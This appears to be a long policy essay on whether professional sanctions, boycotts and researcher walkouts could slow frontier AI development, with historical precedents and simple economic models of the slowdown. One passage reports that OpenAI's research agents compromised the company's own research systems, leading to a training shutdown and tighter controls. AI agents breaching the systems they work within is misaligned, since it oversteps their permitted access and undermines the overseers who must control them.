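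The NIH's penalties appear in the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the ruling on his appeal:

- It withheld $162,283 that was due on a grant for research on mice.
- It required its own approval, on top of the university's, before he did further research on people or with regulated recombinant DNA.
- It sent the investigators' report to every NIH institute that funded him, so that each could reconsider its grants.
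- It had the same report put in front of anyone reviewing his future applications.

Cook-Deegan writes that several of his grants ended early, though the ruling mentions only one that the NIH withheld, with conditions on the others.

Cline argued that UCLA's committee was slow, gave him no feedback and lacked expertise, and that recombinant genes were no riskier than unregulated ones. One member of the NIH council that considered his case thought that taking away his grant was too harsh. The appeals board accepted that the committee might have been at fault, but did not excuse him for that reason. It also gave no weight to the claim that the experiments had done no harm, because other scientists were entitled to worry about what unreviewed work might do.

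The NIH could do all this because it paid for Cline's research and had written rules, which it had sent to more than 25,000 grant holders. It also gave him a fair hearing. Its committee asked him and UCLA for more information three times, showed him a draft of its report and invited his comments. A profession that wants to punish members without the backing of a court would benefit from copying that procedure.

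Cook-Deegan calls the punishment "swift and fair" and thinks the damage to Cline's reputation mattered most. The punishment was fair but not swift, since eighteen months passed between the experiments and the letter that stopped his grant. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time.

He also concludes that moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". Biologists could tolerate such violations because Cline's breach endangered only two patients. If a single developer could build an AI system that nobody can control, a norm that most developers obey would not be enough.

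### Embryo editing with private money

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. A Chinese court later convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* recounts. The court also fined him and convicted two colleagues. The profession already had a norm against such experiments, and several American scientists had known of his plans. Some had advised him against them, but none raised the alarm in public before the twins were born.

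In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy companies, research centres and several thousand specialists called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists the penalties they wanted. Governments should strengthen legal bans, and institutions should deny "academic or financial incentives" to researchers who pursue unsanctioned work and restrict their access to equipment and materials. That autumn, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* also called on funders, journal editors and scientific societies to deny these researchers recognition.

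They repeated the call because companies had ignored it. Reporters found three American startups that aimed to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out, not because other scientists shunned it, and one founder started another company, Origin Genomics. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, invested in Preventive, and a startup with such a wealthy backer doesn't need a public grant or a paper in a good journal.

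Some specialists did agree to help. Preventive's advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing, a more precise way of rewriting DNA, and Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University. Amato wants to begin with rare cases in which every embryo a couple produces would inherit a serious disease, and thinks some people at these companies are naive about how hard it is to do the work ethically. Such advisers may make a company more careful, but they also give it the credibility that the three organisations wanted to deny it.

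Two other restrictions have had more effect. Since about 2015, Congress's annual spending bills have barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one in the United States. The Broad Institute's written licences for prime editing and a related method also prohibit any use for heritable changes, although nonprofit and government laboratories don't need a written licence for internal research.

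Companies may try to get around both by going abroad. Bootstrap Bio has considered adult gene-editing trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and Preventive has reportedly looked at the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, who co-founded another startup, told a meeting in June 2025 that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in one to two years. The three organisations think understanding the risks would take well over a decade.

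Frontier AI companies resemble these startups more than Cline. They raise private money, hire their own specialists and don't need academic approval, and they are far larger than any embryo-editing company. Licences might still restrain them. Leading AI developers already have experience writing terms that restrict a particular kind of research, because they forbid customers, for commercial reasons, to use their models to build competing ones.

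### The boycott of KAIST

AI researchers have organised a real penalty against an institution once, a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading university. In February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the centre was working on armed drones and unmanned submarines, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*.

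On 4 April, 56 AI and robotics experts from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (Crowder, 2018). The president, Sung-Chul Shin, soon denied any such intention, but Walsh said questions remained. Shin then stated that KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity", including work on such weapons (TechCentral.ie, *Killer robot boycott ends*, 2018). The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April (Conn, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, 2018).

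The boycott of KAIST was well designed. Its organisers named one target, said exactly what they would withhold and told the university what would end the boycott. Universities depend on foreign visitors and joint projects for their standing, so the threat was credible even though only 56 people made it.

The boycott's effect is less clear. KAIST gave up nothing it had admitted to planning, and its partnership with Hanwha could continue. Nobody was going to inspect the centre. A frontier AI company would give up far more by making the equivalent promise, because it would have to abandon work it was openly doing and selling.

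### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Three months later, AI researchers and companies pledged not to take part in or support developing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals among the signers. Google DeepMind signed as a company. Its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed, as did Elon Musk, according to Engadget's *DeepMind, Elon Musk and others pledge not to make autonomous AI weapons*. Australian Defence Magazine also lists Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research. Unlike the signers of the later AI statements, these signers made a promise about their own conduct.

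Eight years later, Google had removed the language on weapons from its AI principles, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Its classified Pentagon contract of April 2026 permits "any lawful government purpose". The contract also states that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, The Next Web reports. But Google cannot veto the government's decisions, so legal experts quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* think the restriction on autonomous weapons carries no legal weight.

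Google did withdraw from one Pentagon project, a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It left in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reports that Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were competing in the same contest. The contest's later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them, The Decoder reports.

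Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasts Musk's entry with his signature on the pledge. The entry appears to clearly contradict the pledge, though Musk could reply that a person giving spoken orders still makes the decision to kill, which is what the pledge was meant to protect. The organisers had appointed nobody to settle such disputes and had set no penalty for signers who broke the pledge.

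The Trump administration imposed the heaviest punishment in this area on a company that kept its limits. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and blacklisted it after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Professional penalties have little chance of enforcing a norm when a customer can punish those who obey it this heavily.

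### A norm against reckless scaling

Some people who worry about AI have proposed a broader norm of frowning on massive scaling done with little regard for safety. Scaling means building more capable systems by using more computing power, data and researchers. Colleagues would discourage newcomers from joining a reckless group, stop collaborating with it and stop sharing unpublished know-how. The group's reputation would suffer, and it might find it harder to attract investors.

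The argument for professional punishment is that a research culture takes few resources to change and adapts faster than law. If a government limited the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers set during training), developers could get around the limit by storing each one more precisely. Colleagues who understood the trick would still disapprove. A company that wanted to hide a violation from them would have to deceive experts, probably including some of its own staff.

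But this kind of norm suits a small field in which everyone depends on everyone else's good opinion. The biologists of 1974 worked in such a field, whereas the staff of a frontier AI company can find friends, status and wealth within the company. Know-how now moves between companies mostly when people change jobs, so withholding it from a company would mean refusing to work there. And if the community cut off a group completely, it would lose its influence over that group.

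"Little regard for safety" is also too vague a standard for punishing anyone. Every frontier company has a safety team and would say that it scales responsibly. The norm would be easier to apply if researchers disapproved of any training run above an agreed amount of compute, however careful the developer claimed to be.

### What institutions could do now

Conferences have the most obvious opportunity to punish violations. The largest already send some papers to ethics reviewers. Conferences could also require authors to state how much compute they used and whether AI agents ran the research, and reject papers on work that exceeds an agreed limit. They could refuse sponsorship from companies that exceed it and decline to host workshops on self-improving AI. Rejecting a paper would hardly affect a company, but barring its recruiters would, because companies go to conferences to hire.

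Universities control the joint appointments that let professors work part-time at AI companies, and they could withdraw permission for work on frontier training. They could also attach conditions to internal grants. In 2020, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI began releasing some grants only after applicants passed a review of their project's risks to society. A university could require the same kind of review for any project that would make frontier models more capable.

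Safety organisations face a harder choice. Many safety staff at frontier companies came through fellowships and training programmes that these organisations run, and the companies rely on outside evaluators to test their models. A training programme could stop placing its graduates in teams that build more capable systems without much harm to safety. But an evaluator who refuses to test a model may only lead the company to release it with less testing. Evaluators would do better to agree with one another to test only for companies that let them publish the results.

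All of these institutions would need to publish the rule before punishing anyone for breaking it. They would also need to start with the people who make the decisions, because a chief scientist who approves a forbidden training run is far more responsible for it than a new graduate who maintains the code. People who stop breaking the rule should be able to return in good standing, or they will have no reason to stop.

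### Academic freedom

Jack Ruina, an MIT engineering professor who had once run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, opposed this kind of pressure in the 1980s, when many academics were refusing money from the US missile defence programme. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he shares their concern about the programme's goals but urges "extreme caution" in pressing colleagues about what research to do and whose money to accept. Researchers depend on each other's judgement for publication and promotion, and he argues that extending that judgement to which causes are just damages the academic enterprise.

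Universities already restrict research for reasons other than academic merit. UCLA's committee stopped Cline's proposal in order to protect patients, and few people would call that a violation of academic freedom. A moratorium on dangerous AI would be the same kind of rule if it forbade a hazardous procedure regardless of the researcher's politics or sponsor. Ruina's objection is much stronger when experts disagree about whether the hazard exists, because then the majority would be punishing a minority for its scientific opinion.

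Dissenters can be punished even when they obey the rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had helped to write the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, said publicly that the dangers were imaginary. When a campaign group found that a form was missing from the NIH's files, the agency suspended his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months. Investigators eventually found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines. Cook-Deegan suspects that Thomas's outspokenness had made him a tempting target.

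Researchers are free to choose their collaborators, so the KAIST boycott took away nobody's freedom. Voting against someone's promotion is different, because a promotion committee has power over that person's career. It should use that power only to enforce a written rule.

### Punishing lawful conduct

Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby, ethicists quoted by The Hastings Center, objected to the anaesthesiologists' rule because executions are legal. They accepted that a private association such as the AMA may censure or expel members, but they saw certification as different because doctors need it to earn a living and the public relies on it as evidence of competence. They also pointed to assisted dying laws in Oregon and Washington, which forbid professional bodies to punish doctors who take part. A legislature that wanted frontier AI built could protect AI researchers in the same way.

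A profession can reasonably expect more of its members than the law does. Doctors, for example, have long accepted duties, such as confidentiality, that go beyond what the law asks of other people. The penalty that troubled Nelson and Ashby most, loss of certification, doesn't exist in AI because researchers aren't certified. An AI researcher shunned by universities and conferences could still earn a very good living.

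Their other argument is harder to answer for AI. They thought a doctor at an execution could spare the prisoner needless pain, so keeping doctors away might make a lawful act crueller without preventing it. Many safety researchers give a similar reason for working at frontier companies. If the profession punished everyone there, the most conscientious people would probably leave first, and the training would continue without them. The norm could exempt safety staff, but companies could relabel jobs as easily as they could relabel research. Judging people by their work rather than their title would avoid some of this, but outsiders would need to know more than they do now about what happens inside the companies.

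### Secrecy and a divided field

Penalties give people a reason to hide what they do. When the US government stopped funding research on human in vitro fertilisation, the work moved to private clinics. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct way to influence the research. Executions have also become more secretive. *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update*, from the Death Penalty Information Center, describes officials making false statements and keeping media witnesses out. Political and legal pressure probably explains this secrecy better than the anaesthesiologists' rule does.

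Secrecy also makes forbidden work harder. People who hide a project can't recruit openly or ask outsiders for help, and any of them may talk, as the rumours about Cline showed. A frontier training run needs a large staff and a data centre, so it would be harder to conceal than two injections. But AI companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so they would lose less from secrecy than academics. Colleagues could reduce the incentive to hide by being more lenient with people who report their own breaches, as regulators often are.

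The field might also split in two, with each side holding its own conferences and trusting only its own reviewers. Embryo editing shows how this could begin. In June 2025 about 100 people, including investors, scientists and startup founders, met in Berkeley to discuss editing embryos and other reproductive technology. They had their own community, in which the disapproval of the established societies mattered little. They met at Lighthaven, a centre used by the rationalists, many of whom want researchers to stop building dangerous AI. People who want one scientific norm enforced may have sincere reasons for resisting another. One organiser, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, told Undark that AI would probably destroy the world and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing this.

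A split would be dangerous in AI because safety researchers inside and outside the companies need to exchange results. The profession could protect this exchange by exempting safety findings from any boycott. It would also do better to wait until a clear majority supports the norm before starting one, because a minority that tries to exclude the majority will end up isolated.

### Antitrust limits on professional codes

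American law restricts what a profession can forbid its members to do. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good, so only Congress, not a profession, can make an exception on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

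This is awkward for an AI moratorium, because its supporters often argue that competition between developers is what makes AI dangerous. A code that forbade members to build better systems would also keep products off the market. The society's lawyers could reply that the code prohibits a hazardous act and doesn't regulate prices or customers. The court left room for ethical rules that don't suppress competition, but nobody knows how it would treat this one.

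Motive also affects whether the law protects a boycott. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi as political expression. In 1990 it refused that protection to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Academics who shun a company because they fear its work look more like the Mississippi boycotters. Employees of a rival company could look more like the lawyers, since they might profit if the target fell behind. Agreements between the companies themselves carry greater legal risk. A professional society would face less legal risk if it published its judgement of which work is dangerous and left each member to decide whom to work with.

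## How much a refusal by researchers would slow AI

If many researchers refused to work on frontier AI, the effect on progress would depend on how much the companies needed them. Thousands of scientists made a similar refusal in 1985 and 1986, when they pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a Pentagon programme to defend against Soviet nuclear missiles.

### The missile defence pledge

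President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, which critics called Star Wars. In 1984 the Pentagon office in charge set up a branch to fund university research, and the following spring it began recruiting academics. It quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. The office boasted about the response, which helped provoke opponents into writing a pledge not to seek or accept its money.

More than 6,500 scientists signed within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. About 3,700 of them taught at universities and 2,800 were graduate students. Fifty-seven percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments signed. The physicist John Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, later counted nearly 7,000 signers, including 21 Nobel laureates.

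The pledge had little effect on the programme's staffing. In the first months of 1986, its university branch received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had money for only a tenth of them. If half the applicants had joined the boycott, the branch would still have had five proposals for every grant. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said that most signers worked in fields it didn't need anyway. He had an interest in saying so, but a physicist who would never have applied for the money lost nothing by refusing it. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who expected the pledge to have some effect, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

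The number of proposals doesn't show how good they were. So many leading physicists stayed away that the office may have had to choose from weaker applicants. That would have slowed the research even if every post was filled.

Congress was the more promising target. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped the opposition would slow funding for the programme, and Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for. But it also had to consider a large budget deficit and a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences, so nobody can say how much of the cut was due to the pledge. *Discursive Choices*, a scholarly study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement that crossed between science and politics. It credits the scientists with furthering their challenge to military research at universities,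 which is not the same as delaying a weapon.

Unlike the SDI office, an AI company has plenty of money and a shortage of people who can do the work, so a refusal should slow it more. How much more depends on what the research needs besides people.

### A simple model

Suppose that AI research needs only labour and compute, and that

rate of progress ∝ *L*ᵃ × *C*¹⁻ᵃ,

where *L* is research labour, *C* is compute, and *a* is the weight of labour, a number between 0 and 1. For small changes, 1% less labour slows progress by about *a*%. If a share *s* of researchers leaves and compute stays the same, the rate falls to (1 − *s*)ᵃ of what it was. With *a* = 0.5, losing 20% of researchers leaves 0.8⁰·⁵ = 0.894 of the rate, a cut of about 11%.

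AI systems now do some of the labour too. Suppose they supply *m* times as much as the human researchers and can substitute for them fully. The rate then falls to

((1 − *s* + *m*) / (1 + *m*))ᵃ.

If AI does three times as much of the work as human researchers, a refusal by 20% of those researchers removes only 5% of the total labour and slows progress by about 2.5%.

| Researchers who leave | Slowdown with no AI labour | Slowdown if AI supplies three times the human labour |
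|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 29% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 68% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 13% |

The 4% in the top row is roughly the share of staff at the main labs who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. An 11% slowdown that lasts a year delays progress by about five and a half weeks, and a 2.5% slowdown over the same period delays it by nine days.

Some supporters of a norm against reckless scaling have guessed, without much confidence, that a refusal by a fifth of researchers might delay dangerous AI by five years. The model gives a much shorter delay. Even if AI did none of the research, work that would have taken five years would take about seven months longer. Doubling the time would require three-quarters of the researchers to leave and stay away.

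The bottom row shows that full substitution is too strong an assumption. If every researcher at every lab stopped working, progress would fall below 87% of its old speed, because nobody would be deciding what the AI systems should work on. The right-hand column is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the slowdown than a forecast.

The model also assumes that all researchers are equally productive, that nobody replaces those who leave, and that the rest work exactly as before. It pools all the labs, although in practice a lab whose staff all stayed would hardly slow. It keeps *a* the same however many people leave.

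### How much labour matters

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to estimate *a* from company spending. If an extra dollar spent on staff produced more progress than an extra dollar spent on chips, a sensible company would move money from chips to staff until the returns were equal. At that point, under some standard assumptions, labour's weight, *a*, equals its share of the cost. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model, which would put *a* at about 0.33. Companies don't publish what they spend on running AI agents for research, so outsiders can't add the agents' share of the cost to the staff's.

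Another way is to ask how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. If the answer is *x* times, then *x*ᵃ = 2. Anthropic's engineers reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that estimate and guesses that making researchers about 5 times as productive would be enough. As the writer understands it, the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8 times.

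| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Weight of labour, *a* | Slowdown if 20% leave, no AI labour | Slowdown if 20% leave, AI supplies three times the human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.50 | 11% | 2.5% |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 9% | 2.2% |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 4% | 1.0% |

So *a* = 0.5 is rather high, and a walkout would probably slow AI less than the first table suggests. These speed-ups also describe the same people working faster, which raises output more than adding people does, because a larger team duplicates some work and spends more time coordinating. For the same reason, losing a fifth of a team may reduce its output by less than a fifth.

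### Whether compute can replace people

The formula above implicitly assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily a company can make up for missing researchers with extra compute. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having more of one is of little use without more of the other.

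Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and research labour strong substitutes.

They then re-estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute, because frontier models keep getting larger and each such experiment needs more compute every year. The new estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

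A small walkout would have about the same effect whether σ is 2.58 or 1. With equal weights on labour and compute, losing 20% of researchers would slow progress by 10% in the first case and 11% in the second. If σ is zero, the effect depends on which input is scarcer. A lab with more chips than its researchers can use would slow by the full 20%, while a lab whose researchers already wait for chips might not slow at all until enough of them had left to end the wait. The estimates differ more for a very large walkout. Losing 90% of researchers would slow progress by 54% if σ is 2.58, and by 90% if σ is zero and researchers are the scarce input.

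The estimates rest on only 27 data points, one per company per year. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest ways companies could collect better evidence, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would also show how much a walkout would slow progress.

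### How much of the research AI already does

The figure of three times the human labour is close to one that OpenAI has reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time. Agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human workday, and an hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Some agents spend the day watching a training run for errors, which a person would check only occasionally.

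OpenAI's other figures suggest that its agents still depend heavily on people. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.

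Anthropic published its own measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development. In *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, published on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, 杨 explained that "leading" means a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work, and that the share was under 1% in February. 杨 also reported that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, with about 30,000 agents running at once, but did none of the measured work fully on its own.

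None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

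Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the acceleration fell to a factor of 1.4.

METR's estimate gives a rough check on the three-to-one figure. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made research 1.8 times as fast. With *a* = 0.5, matching that speed without AI would take 1.8² = 3.24 times the human labour, so AI would be supplying a little over twice as much labour as people. Losing 20% of the people would then slow progress by about 3%. The slowdown would be about 7% with METR's low figure of 1.3 times, and 1.5% with its high figure of 3 times.

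This estimate still assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, and only people can do some of them. As AI improves, the share of human-only tasks shrinks, but until it reaches zero, those tasks can hold back everything else. If people were already the bottleneck, losing 20% of them would slow the labour side of research by up to 20% however many agents a lab ran, and the overall slowdown would return to about 11%. But a lab could move its remaining people to the tasks that agents can't do, so losing a typical fifth of the staff would probably slow research overall by somewhere between 2.5% and 11%.

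That range will probably move down. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would accelerate by itself, without any growth in staff or compute, if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by more than 15%. They estimate that each point raised it by at most 9% over the past two years, based on spreading the fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's engineers over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the productivity gain from each point is growing. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

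### Who leaves, and who replaces them

The effect on a company would depend on which researchers refused, since those it lost would not be an average fifth of its researchers. Only a few people know how to keep a training run stable on tens of thousands of chips, or which ideas failed three years ago and why. OpenAI says that a failure at any one stage can hold up the whole research process, so losing a small team that runs one stage could slow a company more than the team's size suggests.

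Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom produce half of its research, and assume *a* = 0.5 and no AI labour. If 200 people leave but all of those 50 stay, progress slows by about 5%. If all 50 are among the 200, it slows by about 35%. Organisers of a pledge therefore need to know who has signed as well as how many. Ionson used a version of this argument to dismiss the SDI pledge.

Knowledge that only a few researchers have may be becoming more widely available, though. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Some teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

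Companies can also hire replacements. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, a lab that lost 20% of its staff would return to its old size in two and a half to four months. It would still be smaller than if no one had left, and new staff take time to become useful. Hiring from a rival only moves staff within the field, so additional researchers would come from universities and other industries, where many people would like a job at a frontier lab, just as thousands of academics once wanted missile defence grants.

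The most careful researchers might be the first to leave, since a pledge to stop appeals most to people who are worried. A walkout would then harm safety more than it slowed progress. For example, a lab might have 900 people making models more capable and 100 working on safety. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second left, 85 people in all, the lab's progress would slow by about 2.5%.

There is little evidence on whether a refusal would lead safety researchers to leave AI companies. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, had worked on training models, not on safety, while Hubinger, a safety researcher there, stayed. The pledge proposed in May mostly avoids this problem by letting signers continue safety research. But a capabilities team could still lose a worried engineer who may be the only person on it asking for more testing.

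### Catching up after a pause

Computing time lost while chips sit idle can't be recovered. But when a pause ends, companies may make up much of the delay by using all the chips they bought and the ideas their researchers had in the meantime.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. If all frontier research stopped for six months while companies kept buying chips at that rate, they would restart with 1.8 times as much compute. With *a* = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, they would then make progress 1.35 times as fast as when they stopped. A milestone that was two years away when the pause began would arrive about two months late. The delay is shorter than the pause because the six lost months, when compute was scarcest, would have supplied only 15% of the two years' progress. A milestone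 one year away would arrive about three and a half months late.

A backlog of ideas would shorten the delay further. But the delay would be longer if investors became worried and the companies bought fewer chips, or if researchers needed time to return to their earlier pace. Companies that use AI to do their research would also restart with the same AI they had when they stopped.

If a halt covers only some kinds of work, companies can use the freed compute for other work before the halt ends. OpenAI has published an example. On 20 July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found early evidence that its newest model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and allowed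 researchers to run it only in more secure environments.

In the following week, OpenAI's researchers used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class. They used 17% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall because those models had already been using far more. OpenAI concluded that compute naturally shifts to other uses when new controls appear. The restriction did slow work on Astra, which was its purpose. But if researchers refused to work on the largest models and their employer used the compute for thousands of smaller experiments, some of the results would go into the next large model once the refusal ended.

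### Three delays compared

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the effect of three measures under discussion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

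| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

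The longest interruption to a single run therefore has by far the smallest effect. The six-week delay happens once, and research continues throughout. Staff can run experiments on the chips that the training run would have used. When the run starts, it can include what they have learned, which makes up for most of the delay, as in the catch-up model.

A waiting period applies to every new model and slows the feedback loop, because during each wait people have to do their research with the previous, weaker model. The effect is about twice as large on the later milestone as on the earlier one, probably because AI is doing nearly all of the research by then. A model that arrives late starts work on its successor late, and the successor then has to wait as well.

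All of these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland describes those for the 60-to-90-day wait as the middle of wide distributions. They also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day estimates assume that Anthropic's experiment lasts for the whole period when AI is speeding up its own development, which Anthropic has not promised. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to find the current measures small, but the ranking of the three measures would be hard to reverse.

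In the simple model, if a fifth of all researchers stayed away for a year, the field would lose between nine days and five and a half weeks. If everyone waited 60 days before using a new model, that would probably delay full automation of AI research by longer than the year-long absence would, and nobody would have to give up a job. But almost everyone would have to wait. If a fifth of a lab's researchers waited and the rest started using the model immediately, the lab would lose very little.

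## Rival companies and countries, and the need for official backing

A halt works only if nearly everyone joins it. Suppose that 20 groups could build the forbidden system, and each has an independent 5% chance of continuing despite the halt. The chance that all 20 stop is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one continues is about 64%. To reduce that to below 10%, each group's chance of continuing would have to fall to about 0.5%.

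| Capable groups | Each has a 1% chance of defecting | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The groups' choices would not really be independent, because once one group carries on, the others have less reason to stop, and a halt that is visibly holding may keep doubters in. The calculation also counts any defection as total failure, although a small laboratory far behind the leaders would do much less damage than a leading one. But the table shows the two ways to protect a halt: reduce the number of groups that could break it, or make each one less likely to. Scientists can help with the second by persuading and shunning people. Governments can do both, because they can restrict the sale of chips and punish people who break the law.

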